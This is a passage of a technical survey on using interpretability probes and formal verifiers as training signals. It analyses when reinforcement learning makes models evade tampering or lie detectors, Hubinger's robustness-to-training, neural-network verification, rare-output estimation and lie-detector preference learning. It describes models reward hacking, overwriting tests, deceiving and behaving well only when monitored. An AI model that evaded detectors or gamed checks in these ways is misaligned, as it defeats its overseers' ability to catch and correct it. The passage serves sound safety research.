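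With Gaussian noise and enough copies of the model, evolution strategies estimate the full gradient of the score. If the score includes a detector that reads each copy's activations, copies whose activations lower the reading get credit for it. The estimate therefore includes the activation term, even though no gradient passes through the probe. Qiu and colleagues report less reward hacking with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning, which they attribute to scoring many nearby models instead of one. But they tested this with rewards for outputs, so whether it would hold for a detector inside the model is an open question. Avoiding backpropagation through the probe isn't enough to show that it would.

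### What the policy happens to sample

The arguments above concern which way an update can push the model. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* also argues that, with an accurate probe, training will mostly reinforce honest attempts. Suppose the first batch has 32 attempts, of which 16 tamper. An accurate probe will miss very few of those 16, so nearly all the attempts that pass it and are reinforced will be honest.

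Take a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe misses 5% of the 16 tampering attempts, or 0.8 on average, and passes 99% of the 16 honest ones, or 15.84. About 5% of what passes is missed tampering. That figure depends heavily on how much honest work there is in the batch:

| Tampering attempts out of 32 | Missed tampering | Honest attempts that pass | Missed tampering as a share of what passes |
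|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 30.69 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 15.84 | 4.8% |
| 28 | 1.40 | 3.96 | 26% |
| 31 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 61% |
| 32 | 1.60 | 0 | 100% |

When 31 of 32 attempts are tampering, most of the attempts that the same probe passes are tampering too. This favours switching the probe on early. At the starting tampering rate of 0.09% in *Steering RL Training*, missed tampering would make up about one in 22,000 of the attempts that pass. Once the model had learned to overwrite the test function, a much larger share of the attempts the probe had to check would have been tampering.

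The argument also depends on honest attempts succeeding, and this matters more than the probe's accuracy. If 16 of the 32 attempts are again tampering, but the problems are hard, all the tampering might pass the tests while only one of the 16 honest attempts does. The attempts that pass both the tests and the probe would then consist, on average, of 0.8 tampering attempts and 0.99 honest ones, so 45% of them would be tampering. If the policy can't solve the problems at all, every attempt with full reward is tampering that the probe missed.

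According to the post, reinforcement learning selects among things the policy already does, so the effect of training on a probe depends on what makes the probe's score vary. If 99% of that variation comes from whether the model represents itself as tampering, and 1% comes from whatever makes the probe fail, then training should change how often the model tampers much faster than how often the probe fails, as long as both are about equally easy to learn.

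That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose the probe's misses belong to particular kinds of output that the policy can learn to produce. Suppose also that, in the batch with 16 tampering attempts, training eliminates everything the probe flags and keeps the rest in proportion. Tampering falls from 50% of attempts to 4.8%, which is a big improvement, but the probe's true positive rate falls from 95% to zero. A frozen copy doesn't prevent this, because the rate falls without any change to the probe or to the activations behind any given output.

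Suppose instead that the probe's misses are random and don't depend on anything the policy controls. Then the policy can't learn to evade the probe. With λ = 2 and scores of 0.95 for a catch and 0.05 for a miss, a successful tampering attempt earns −0.9 when the probe catches it and 0.9 when it doesn't, or −0.81 on average. Honest failure earns −0.1. Training therefore makes every kind of tampering less likely, and the probe still catches 95% of the tampering that remains.

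Real misses presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Before training, researchers could check whether the attempts their probe misses have anything in common, but the sample won't include kinds of output that the policy hasn't yet produced.

The argument also assumes that the policy isn't trying to beat the probe. The post concedes that the argument probably fails for a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the detector. It compares weaker systems to a person whose brain scans feed a 99.9% accurate lie detector, and who would find it hard to work out how to defeat it. One commenter replied that such a person could drift towards whatever kinds of lying the detector registers weakly. The post answers that a model in training gets no feedback during an attempt, because the reward and the update come afterwards. That rules out adjusting within one attempt, but the policy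 could still drift gradually over many batches without any awareness of the detector.

### The easiest path

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that adding any term to the loss or reward creates pressure to break it, and that training generally finds the easiest way to do well. If breaking the detector is the only way to do well, the detector must be very robust. But if the policy can also do well by behaving as intended, the detector only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement.

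In the running example with λ = 2, an honest solution and tampering that evades the detector both earn 0.9, so a policy that can solve the problem gains nothing by evading. A policy that can't solve it earns −0.1 for failing honestly, so it gains one point by evading. Raising λ doesn't narrow that gap, because it lowers both rewards equally. Setting problems that the policy can sometimes solve does help, as does giving partial credit for an honest failure.

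Nanda says this "seems to somewhat work", citing his group's work on CAFT, which deletes the directions representing unwanted concepts while the model trains. He expects such methods to do best when the training data fits several ways of generalising well and the method steers the model between them. The model can then avoid the unwanted generalisation without fitting the data less well.

The same idea explains why many people distrust a probe in the loss. A tendency to tamper may involve many parts of the network, while a simple probe reads one direction in the activations at one place. If the gradient can reach that direction, changing the reading probably takes a much smaller change to the weights than removing the tendency. When the probe is in the reward instead, no gradient passes through it, so the policy has to lower the score through what it writes, and honest work may well be the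 easiest way to do that.

But a commenter in the same thread expects reinforcement learning to be worse. The commenter argues that backpropagating through a particular probe will most likely defeat only that probe, whereas a policy that learns by reinforcement to avoid triggering a probe will have learned something that defeats other probes too.

Nanda replied that nobody knows and somebody should do the research. The objection is compatible with the mathematics, though, because the two-term gradient bears on how likely evasion is, while the commenter is worried about how far it spreads to other detectors once it happens. A gradient through a probe contains precise information about that probe's weights, and a solution fitted to those weights may not evade a probe with different ones. A reward contains no such information, so evasion has to come from changes to the outputs and the computation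 behind them, which could affect many detectors together. Evasion under reinforcement learning might therefore be rarer but more damaging. How far it spreads could matter more than how often it happens for developers who rely on a second probe as their held-out detector.

### Fixed and retrained probes

A *frozen probe*, unlike a frozen copy, is a classifier that stays fixed while the policy it reads continues to change. Developers can instead retrain the probe at intervals, say every 100 steps, by collecting new activations from the current policy and refitting the classifier.

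Retraining the probe as the policy trains makes evasion harder, because the policy's tampering has to become undetectable to any classifier of that type that developers could fit, not just to one frozen probe. Nanda accepts that retraining would probably make the method more effective, but it worries him more than using a frozen probe, because any evasion that does occur would leave a model whose representations nobody can easily probe. If developers train against a frozen probe and it stops working, they can probably fit a new one to the finished model.

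A commenter challenged him on this by dividing the possible results into three:

- The model drops the behaviour and its representations stay readable.
- The model shifts its representations, but a retrained probe can still read them.
- The model shifts its representations and retraining no longer helps.

The commenter says that Nanda seems willing to risk the last outcome when he trains against a frozen probe, and that he has given no reason to think the risk is higher for a model that has already shifted its representations once. If a new probe could track the earlier shift, another could probably track the next one.

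Nanda answers that repeated retraining puts much more optimisation pressure on the property of being readable by probes, and will eventually break it. The commenter's argument addresses the risk of a single round, but developers would run many, and the total risk grows with each round even if the risk per round stays the same. For example, if each retraining has a 2% chance of ending in the last outcome, a run of 2,000 steps with a retraining every 100 steps has 20 such chances, and the total risk is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the rounds are independent.

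The same commenter also proposes refitting the probe to labelled examples at every step and backpropagating through the fitting procedure. Merely shifting the representation would then not evade the probe, because the probe would shift with it. The commenter acknowledges that the model might still learn to encode the distinction in a form that no linear probe can read, but doubts that training would often lead there, because needlessly complicated internal structure is hard to learn. No experiment in the thread tests this. The proposal also deliberately uses the activation term that other proposals try to remove, so it depends heavily on the examples representing the tampering that matters.

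### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who looks to the brain for ideas about AI safety, calls the usual argument against training on interpretability 100% right. In 2026 he nevertheless proposed an arrangement that avoids the most direct form of that objection, based on something similar that humans seem to have.

Byrnes's example is compassion. A person feels bad when a friend is suffering, and also when they only believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is on another continent and no sight or sound triggers the feeling. Byrnes concludes that the brain's innate reward system responds to particular activity in the person's learned world-model. This makes it a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward includes a reading of the learner's internal activity. Yet people don't generally escape the discomfort by losing track of who is suffering.

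Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, beliefs include the person's model of the world and the plans they can conceive of, and they improve by predicting what happens next. Desires are a learned rule for scoring thoughts and plans. If b is the list of numbers that represents a plan, the plan's desirability is the weighted sum w·b, where w is the list of learned weights. The interpretability system reads b, and its reading affects the reward. The reward changes w but not how the belief system produces b, so it can't directly train the belief system to misrepresent a plan.

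This removes the activation term from the two-term gradient while the detector still reads the live system. A frozen copy also removes that term, but the detector then reads an old model that lacks anything the policy has learned since. Byrnes's belief system keeps learning, but only from its predictions.

On 13 February 2026 Byrnes corrected his account. Training the belief system to predict doesn't push it to invent a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm, or to move towards one. But if the belief system already contains such a plan and the plan comes up by chance, it escapes the penalty, and the reward makes the system choose it more often. A plan that partly avoids the alarm may earn part of the benefit, which would let the system move towards full evasion in steps. This is the output term applied to plans instead of text. Byrnes still thinks the arrangement is much less obviously doomed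 than training a language model on a probe, since the reward can't reshape the beliefs directly, but he accepts that it may not be viable.

He doesn't think compassion is robust in humans either. People can learn, without noticing, to steer their attention away from whatever triggers a painful social reaction, while still understanding the other person's situation. Their belief stays accurate, but its connection to the reward weakens. An AI system that did the same would know it was deceiving someone, but the detector would not detect it.

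A larger difficulty is that language models have no separate compartment for desires. They use the same weights to predict text and choose actions, and reinforcement learning updates all of those weights. *Gradient routing* might create the separation by masking the gradient so that a given kind of training signal changes only a chosen part of the network. Developers could then let updates from the interpretability reward reach the parameters responsible for desires and block them from those responsible for beliefs. Nobody has shown that a large model contains such a division, or that training could impose one without making the model less capable. A commenter who suggested the idea to Byrnes also asked whether training on the reward might still undermine the detector indirectly.

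A crude way to separate the probe from training is to apply reward updates only to the layers above the one it reads. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer computes its activations from those of the layers below, so a given text would always produce the same score, as it does with a frozen copy. But the probe could not detect anything new that the upper layers learn to compute. A useful separation has to keep everything relevant to tampering in the part of the model that the probe reads, even as the model learns.

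### Robustness to training as a requirement

These proposals all try to reduce the pressure on the detector, whereas Hubinger, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), asks for detectors that can withstand it. He calls a transparency tool *robust to training* if it stays accurate even when developers train directly on its output. In his example, a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and developers add a term to the loss that rewards the opposite report. If the tool is robust to training, they end up with a model that doesn't care about gold coins. If it isn't, they may get a model that still cares about them even though the tool reports that it doesn't.

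Robustness is a much stronger requirement than accuracy. An accurate probe only has to be correct on the models that ordinary training produces, while a robust one must be correct on every model that training *on the probe* could produce. That includes models that training would reach only because the probe gets them wrong.

Hubinger distinguishes best-case from worst-case robustness to training by what the tool has to establish. A best-case tool explains some chosen part of a model, while a worst-case tool answers a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains any deceptive planning. Developers mostly need worst-case answers for safety, because they want to know that no part of the model is dangerous. In 2022 Hubinger described progress on even the best-case form as "essentially nonexistent". He said he would consider solving alignment solidly within reach once the worst-case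 form was achieved for models that aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Hubinger treats models that actively deceive their developers as an even harder problem. He thinks they are more dangerous to a detector than gradient descent is, even though gradient descent has direct access to a model's internals and uses far more computation than the model does when it runs. Gradient descent works by small local steps that people could in principle follow, while a deceptive model might be as capable as a person at planning how to avoid detection. The sampling argument also stops working once the policy reasons about the probe.

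To get around this, Hubinger suggests looking for something that deception requires instead of for deception itself. A model that deceives its trainers to pursue later goals has to plan ahead, so robustly keeping its planning horizon short might prevent the deception from developing. The approach fails if the bad behaviour can arise without the supposed precondition, and he notes that a model with a short horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

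To make tools robust, he proposes that researchers study the changes training makes as they happen. If they understand why an update altered a weight, they can tell whether the update removed the unwanted property or exploited a flaw in the tool. This would also let them estimate, without relying on a detector's output, how often training on that detector leads to evasion, which the selection model gives no way to do. The approach requires a far more detailed understanding of training than a probe does.

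A statistical detector can at best be partly robust to training, and only for a given amount of training pressure and a given type of model. A sound verifier fully meets Hubinger's definition, but only for the exact property it verifies.

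## Formal proofs as a training objective

Training against a sound verifier requires a property that can be written as a formula about the network and that the verifier can prove. Most work of this kind involves small networks that steer simulated vehicles or robots, for which a requirement like "never leave this region" is easy to write down.

### From a bound to a loss

For example, a single neuron might compute y = max(0, wx − 1), with weight w = 2 and an input x anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The output y must never exceed 1. Testing a few inputs could easily miss the violation, because every x up to 1.0 passes. A verifier computes the whole range of outputs at once. Since wx lies between 1.8 and 2.2, wx − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. These values are all positive, so y has the same range. The upper bound of 1.2 exceeds the limit by 0.2.

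That shortfall can serve as a loss. For weights near 2 the upper bound is 1.1w − 1, so the loss is

max(0, (1.1w − 1) − 1)

and its gradient with respect to w is 1.1. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers w by 0.11 to 1.89, which brings the bound down to 1.079. The neuron still fails, although the verifier has now proved the weaker statement that y never exceeds 1.079. A second step brings w to 1.78 and the bound to 0.958. The loss is now zero, and the neuron provably meets the requirement for every input in the range.

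In larger networks, the bounds can become much wider than the output's true range. Suppose an output is the difference between two identical copies of the original neuron, so it is always zero. If the verifier tracks only that each copy lies between 0.8 and 1.2, it must allow for one copy being at 1.2 while the other is at 0.8. It can then prove only that the difference lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

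*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that avoids much of this by keeping a straight-line formula for each neuron in terms of the input. Both copies become 2x − 1, so they cancel. If x ranged from 0 to 1 instead, the neuron's output would have a kink at x = 0.5, and the verifier would enclose it between two straight lines. The upper line gives 0.5 at the kink, where the true output is 0. When such errors make the bounds too loose, the verifier splits the input range and bounds each piece separately. Splitting at 0.5 makes the bounds on both pieces exact. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

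The verifier first searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the property is false. Otherwise, it computes bounds and keeps splitting until it either proves the property or runs out of time and returns "unknown".

Computing the bounds once takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation, and every step is differentiable. Developers can therefore cover the input set with boxes (a box is a range for each input), compute how far the bound falls short on each box, and use the average shortfall L(θ) as a loss. A property of the weights would cancel out as a reward, so they add this loss to the usual objective J(θ) and maximise

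J(θ) − μ·L(θ)

where μ sets how much the shortfall counts. If the bound on a box stays too loose, training can split that box too.

### Ways of training against a verifier

The most direct design puts *bounds in the loss*. At every training iteration, *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) computes bounds on where the controlled system could be at each of the next several time steps, and a term in the loss favours tight bounds. In one task, the controller had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A simple affine controller (a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant) reached the goal, and its sampled paths avoided the obstacles, but the bounds on its position overlapped one of them, so they did not prove that it would always avoid the obstacles. With a neural network as the controller, the bounds were tight enough to clear the obstacles.

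*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to controllers that work from images. Computing the exact safety score usually takes too much computation, and the tools that compute it aren't differentiable, so the method trains on sound upper and lower bounds instead. A second term in the objective keeps the network close to an existing controller that already performs well. The method isn't strictly reinforcement learning, because this second term imitates a controller instead of learning from sampled rewards, but the safety term would look the same in reinforcement learning.

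In *counterexample-guided training*, developers search for inputs that break the requirement, add them to the training data, and retrain, repeating the cycle until the verifier finds a proof. In the one-neuron example, the search would find x = 1.1 and training would lower the output there. Like a detector, the search can miss violations, but a miss leads to a failed proof rather than a false certificate. Li and colleagues report that this method typically needs a specially designed starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify. They also report that, in a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor task, training on the bounds can produce a model that takes a fifth as long to verify.

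A third design gives the policy a *penalty for measured violations*. Suppose the neighbourhood of some state divides into 100 equal boxes, and the policy would choose an unsafe action in 20 of them. The developer can subtract 0.2λ from the reward for reaching that state. Unlike a single bound for the whole network, this penalty differs from state to state, so it doesn't cancel out. But an ordinary policy gradient treats the penalty as a fixed number, so the policy learns to avoid states near which it would act unsafely, and learns only indirectly to act more safely there.

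All of these designs require a lot of computation over long periods, because the bounds on a system's position tend to widen with each step. *Certificates* avoid this by replacing a statement about the whole future with one about a single step. A Lyapunov function V assigns every state a number, like an energy, that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the system has to approach the target. Suppose the state evolves as x → 1.2x + u, and the controller sets u = −0.5x. The next state is then 0.7x. With V = x², each step multiplies V by 0.49, so a proof about one step shows that the system settles. A barrier function h is used to prove safety in a similar way. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge, and the controller has to ensure that h never decreases at the edge.

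For complicated systems nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so developers train one neural network as the controller and another as the certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for systems subject to random disturbances. It proves that a bound-based loss of zero guarantees a valid certificate. It also proves that the loss for a suitable certificate approaches zero as the boxes get smaller, provided the bounds tighten with them. Smaller boxes can therefore fix loose bounds, but the computing time can be enormous. Dividing each input's range into ten intervals produces 100 boxes for two inputs and a trillion for twelve.

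Developers can also choose an *architecture that is easy to verify*. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, trained networks to play seven Atari games using mostly binary weights, which can take only two values. The standard network they started from has about 1.7 million weights. Simply making it binary ruined its play, so they changed the training algorithm to learn from a full-precision copy and then added two layers:

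| Game | Full precision | Binary, standard training | Binary, new training | Binary, new training, two more layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,113 | 401 | 807 | 4,019 |
| Breakout | 163 | 2.8 | 67 | 156 |
| Enduro | 501 | 0 | 33 | 488 |
| Pong | 19 | −9 | −4 | 18 |
| Q\*bert | 2,017 | 179 | 498 | 2,033 |
| Seaquest | 1,707 | 133 | 872 | 1,698 |
| Space Invaders | 603 | 192 | 353 | 589 |

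The larger binary network nearly matches the original while using about 1/21 of the memory. The verification covered only whether tiny changes in brightness could alter the chosen action in 50 frames of Q\*bert.

A more recent architecture replaces each neuron's usual activation function with a polynomial whose coefficients bound its value. For example, if the coefficients are 0, 0.2 and 1, the neuron's output stays between 0 and 1 for every input in its interval. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses these networks to work backwards from a set of outputs to the inputs that could produce them. This can show which starting states might lead to a failure.

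### Why most proofs still come after training

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a verifier analyses the fixed policy after training. The survey covers only this kind of verification, so it can't show how many researchers put proofs in the training loop. But it shows how limited the tools are even when they have to run only once.

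Most of the methods the survey lists check one decision at a time. A typical property is that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses "forward", even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. Checking whole sequences of decisions also requires a model of the environment, and there are no standard benchmarks for it. The benchmarks the survey reports use fully connected networks on tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft.

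The survey's running times help to explain why proofs usually come at the end of training. Some methods map every input that leads to an unsafe action, which is more useful for repairing a policy than a pass or fail. On a collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sound approximation covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. On a harder task, rejoining an aircraft formation, the same approximation took 656 seconds and covered 78.7%. At that speed, running it after each of 1,000 training updates would take over a week. Training on bounds is practical because a rough bound takes about as much computation as a gradient, but a rough bound often isn't enough for a proof.

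Many projects therefore use the verifier twice, or train with something that takes less computation and leave the proof until the end. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller together with a function similar to V, fixes the weights, and then runs the verifier. It tries regions of different sizes to find the largest one it can certify.

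### What soundness changes

Training can't produce a false certificate, because one inequality holds for every setting of the weights:

the largest y over all inputs in the set ≤ U(θ)

where U(θ) is the verifier's upper bound. If training pushes U(θ) below 1, the largest output must be below 1 too, however training got there. No such inequality connects a probe's score to tampering.

In the selection model, a sound verifier makes both p_u (the probability of a case the detector misses) and f (the share of caught cases that training makes undetectable) zero for the stated property. Schoen's objection about held-out detectors also does not apply, because developers can train against a verifier and still use it for the final check.

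But if p_u is zero, checking alone leaves no risk either. Developers would still have a reason to train on the verifier, because ordinary training may hardly ever produce a network that it can certify. If one run in 1,000 did, developers who only checked would need 1,000 runs on average to get a certified network. Training on the verifier therefore makes it practical to get a certified network at all, whereas training on a detector's reading was an alternative way to reduce risk.

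This protection has limits. Proofs usually treat a network's numbers as exact, but real computers round them, so a complete proof has to account for rounding. Training could also produce a model that passes only because of a bug in the verifier. Probabilistic verifiers give weaker protection by design. In the survey's comparison, they were faster than the sound approximation on every task, and on the collision-avoidance network the fastest took 0.3 seconds instead of 12.8, but their errors ranged up to 0.5%. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a final check, but when the method is used as a training objective, violations could collect where it is wrong.

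### What a proof leaves open

A certificate covers only the property in the formula, which may not capture what developers want. In the survey's navigation example, the property rules out moving forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. A policy that always turned left into a wall would satisfy it. Optimisation makes this worse, because training can settle on any solution that meets the requirement, including ones its author would have rejected. In the one-neuron example, setting w = 0 satisfies y ≤ 1 but makes the output zero for every input.

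The model of the environment can also be wrong. The proof for w = 1.78 assumes that x never exceeds 1.1, but if a sensor once reports 1.2, the output is 1.136 and the requirement fails. Albool and Shoukry prove properties of a simplified, linear version of the loop between Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and its controller. The result is still useful, but its connection to the actual simulator is an empirical claim, which they assess by experiment, and the simulator itself simplifies any physical robot. A controller optimised against the simplified version may also come to rely on the simplifications.

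Training on bounds also usually lowers performance somewhat. In the one-neuron example, two steps reduce the output at x = 0.9 from 0.8 to 0.602, although that output never broke the requirement. If the task needs a value near 0.8 there, the two objectives conflict, and μ determines which one takes priority. A network with more adjustable weights might satisfy both. But some of the training pressure comes from loose bounds, and it makes the network easier to analyse even where it was already safe.

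Scale is the main obstacle to using formal proofs with language models. Verifying networks built from neurons like this one is NP-hard, so the computation can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open problem. A transformer's attention mechanism doesn't break neatly into linear pieces, and its behaviour depends on a history of varying length. To get results for a language model, Albool and Shoukry trained one of their polynomial networks to imitate one block and the classifier of TinyBERT, a small text model. The proofs apply to the imitation, and experiments assess how well they carry over to the original.

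### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

Nearly all these properties relate inputs to outputs. A verifier could just as well certify a statement about activations, since it already bounds every hidden neuron to bound the output. The difficulty is knowing which statement about activations corresponds to a belief or an intention.

The survey comes closest to verifying internal properties in its discussion of policies with memory. For these policies, the verifier checks whether any memory state that could really arise leads to an unsafe action. Standard tools tend to include memory states that no real history could produce, which causes false alarms. Safety is still defined by the policy's actions, and memory matters only because it can lead to an unsafe action.

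*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the resulting explanations to shorten proofs of a model's performance. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so trying them all would prove a model's exact accuracy.

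The models use a simple method. They pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This explanation lets a proof skip most of the cases. Gross and colleagues show, for example, that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. Where the explanation leaves out some small part of the network, the proof assumes that this part has the worst possible effect.

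| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the details of the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one technique for combining errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

Using the explanation cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and still guarantees 95% accuracy. The shortest proofs guarantee much less, although the models are just as accurate as before.

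The technique missing from the last row addresses the problem in the example of the two identical neurons. Suppose one part of a network contributes −y and another contributes y, where y is 0 or 10. The sum is always 0, but a proof that uses the worst case of each part separately adds −10 from the first to 0 from the second, giving −10. Moving the shared dependence on y into one of the parts before taking the worst case gives the correct answer.

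That works when someone understands how the parts are related. Much of what is left over in a trained network looks like noise, and Gross and colleagues have no short explanation of why it doesn't add up to a large error. When they simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They expect this to be a problem in practice for deeper networks. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, but the resulting guarantees would no longer be sound.

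Gross and colleagues didn't train on their bounds, but the form of their theorems would allow it in principle. Each proof consists of a calculation on a model's weights and an argument that, for any model with that architecture, the result never exceeds the model's true accuracy. If training changed the mechanism, the guarantee would weaken but still hold.

These proofs still establish only accuracy, which is a fact about outputs. The explanation of the internals makes the proof shorter but doesn't appear in its conclusion. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same amount of work. A good grade would be some evidence that researchers understand a mechanism, which they would need to do before they could state a property of the mechanism itself.

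### Estimates of rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on compact proofs, has explored ways to estimate how often a model would behave in a certain way, even when that behaviour is far too rare to turn up in testing. This is a weaker goal than proving that the model never behaves that way.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The behaviour was the model choosing a particular token as its top prediction for the next token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

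One family of methods, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having oversampled those inputs. The other family extrapolates from activations. Its better method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into over 4 billion artificial ones, enough to detect events with a probability of around one in a billion. Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates in these experiments, but it has to find an input that produces the output, which is sometimes practically impossible.

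Wu and Hilton point out that developers could train a model to lower such an estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to *adversarial training*, which means finding bad cases and training on them. Training against an estimate based on activations would be new, because it could reduce the probability of a behaviour that nobody has managed to trigger. Wu and Hilton also suggest applying this to models that behave well only in training. Developers would estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might see after release. They would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident.

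An estimate isn't a bound, though, so training on it has the same problem as training on a detector. The model could become safer, or it could change in a way that breaks the independence assumption and makes the estimate too low.

The direction of an estimator's errors therefore matters a good deal. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes another method based on activations. It reaches a rare event through a series of easier steps, just as a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, this method does better than Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one- and four-layer models and roughly matches it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method can do better because it tends to overestimate.

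As a training signal, an estimator that tends to overestimate is more like a verifier's upper bound, but it will keep overestimating only if training doesn't change its pattern of errors. Importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero, which leaves training with nothing to reduce. None of these experiments trained a model on the estimates.

### What "is not deceiving" would have to mean

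A first attempt at a formula might require that, for every conversation x in some set and every statement p on some list,

if the reply asserts p, then b_p(h) ≥ 0

where h stands for the model's activations and b_p is a measure that is positive when the model represents p as true. Each piece of this raises a problem.

The set of conversations has to be explicit and broad enough to matter. Wu and Hilton's models use a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. No verifier could check them one by one, so a proof would need to cover huge groups of conversations together. Replies are also usually sampled, so the formula must either cover every reply the model might give or limit the probability of a bad one.

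"Asserts p" also needs a definition. Wu and Hilton show how to formalise a vague property of text by using a fixed model's answer as the definition. In their example, code counts as buggy if GPT-4, given a particular prompt, answers that it has a bug. This definition is exact, but it includes any mistakes GPT-4 makes, so a proof would guarantee only what GPT-4 would answer, even if that answer is wrong.

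Even with perfect definitions of assertion and belief, the formula wouldn't capture deception. A model writing dialogue for a liar in a novel asserts things it represents as false without deceiving anyone, and a model that misleads someone by selecting true facts still satisfies the formula. A better formula would have to include what the model is trying to make the other person believe, which would require measuring the model's aims as well.

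The usefulness of the proof then depends on how b_p is defined, and the natural candidate is a probe. If developers put the bound for this formula in the loss and training drives the bound to zero, the model may have stopped asserting what it represents as false, or b_p may have stopped tracking what the model represents. The proof would be valid in both cases. Soundness would prevent training from exploiting errors in the verifier, but training could still exploit the definition of b_p. To rule this out, developers would need a definition of belief that stays correct for every set of weights that training could reach, which is what Hubinger meant by robustness to training.

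Some narrower properties can be stated without defining belief. One worry was a coding model that refrains from editing the tests only when it represents the exercise as monitored. Developers could require that the model be equally likely to edit the test file under any two prompts that differ only in whether they mention monitoring. This requirement concerns only inputs and outputs, so a verifier could in principle prove it without determining what the model believes. Current verifiers are far from handling a model of that size, and the proof would cover only the signs of monitoring that someone had thought to include.

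## Experiments with detectors that label training examples

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, so experiments on these models use detectors. One of the designs that put less optimization pressure on the detector applies it to a fixed set of answers before training begins and uses its output to help label which ones are good. The policy then learns from those labels, and the detector isn't used again.

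Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested using a lie detector to help label training examples. Ordinary raters may prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and careful reviewers who would spot the lie are too expensive to use on every answer. A developer could instead pay for a few careful reviews, train a detector on them, and send only flagged answers for further review. Cundy and Gleave note that giving raters a "deception alarm" is equivalent.

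The dataset contains 65,000 examples. Each has some background facts given to an AI assistant, a question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background directly contradicts it.

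Cundy and Gleave trained the detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5% of the examples. It's very accurate, with an AUC of 0.993. However, it runs on a frozen copy of Llama that reads answers written by other language models, so it can't detect whether those models meant to deceive.

### Why lying can still pay

Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters with three rewards: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. They turned these into choices between the two answers in each pair with a standard formula:

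P(rater prefers the lie) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

An undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time. Under this formula, the rate falls to about 12% when the lie is detected, although the paper gives 5%.

The best possible policy under these rewards always lies and never gets caught, as Cundy and Gleave acknowledge. But a policy that lies without regard to the detector gets caught at the true positive rate t, and earns on average

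2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying earns more than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of the lies. Against a detector that catches 57% of lies, ordinary lying earns 0.29 on average, so honesty earns more. If the policy still ends up lying constantly, it has probably learned to tell lies that this detector catches less than a third of the time.

### Learning from new answers or from fixed pairs

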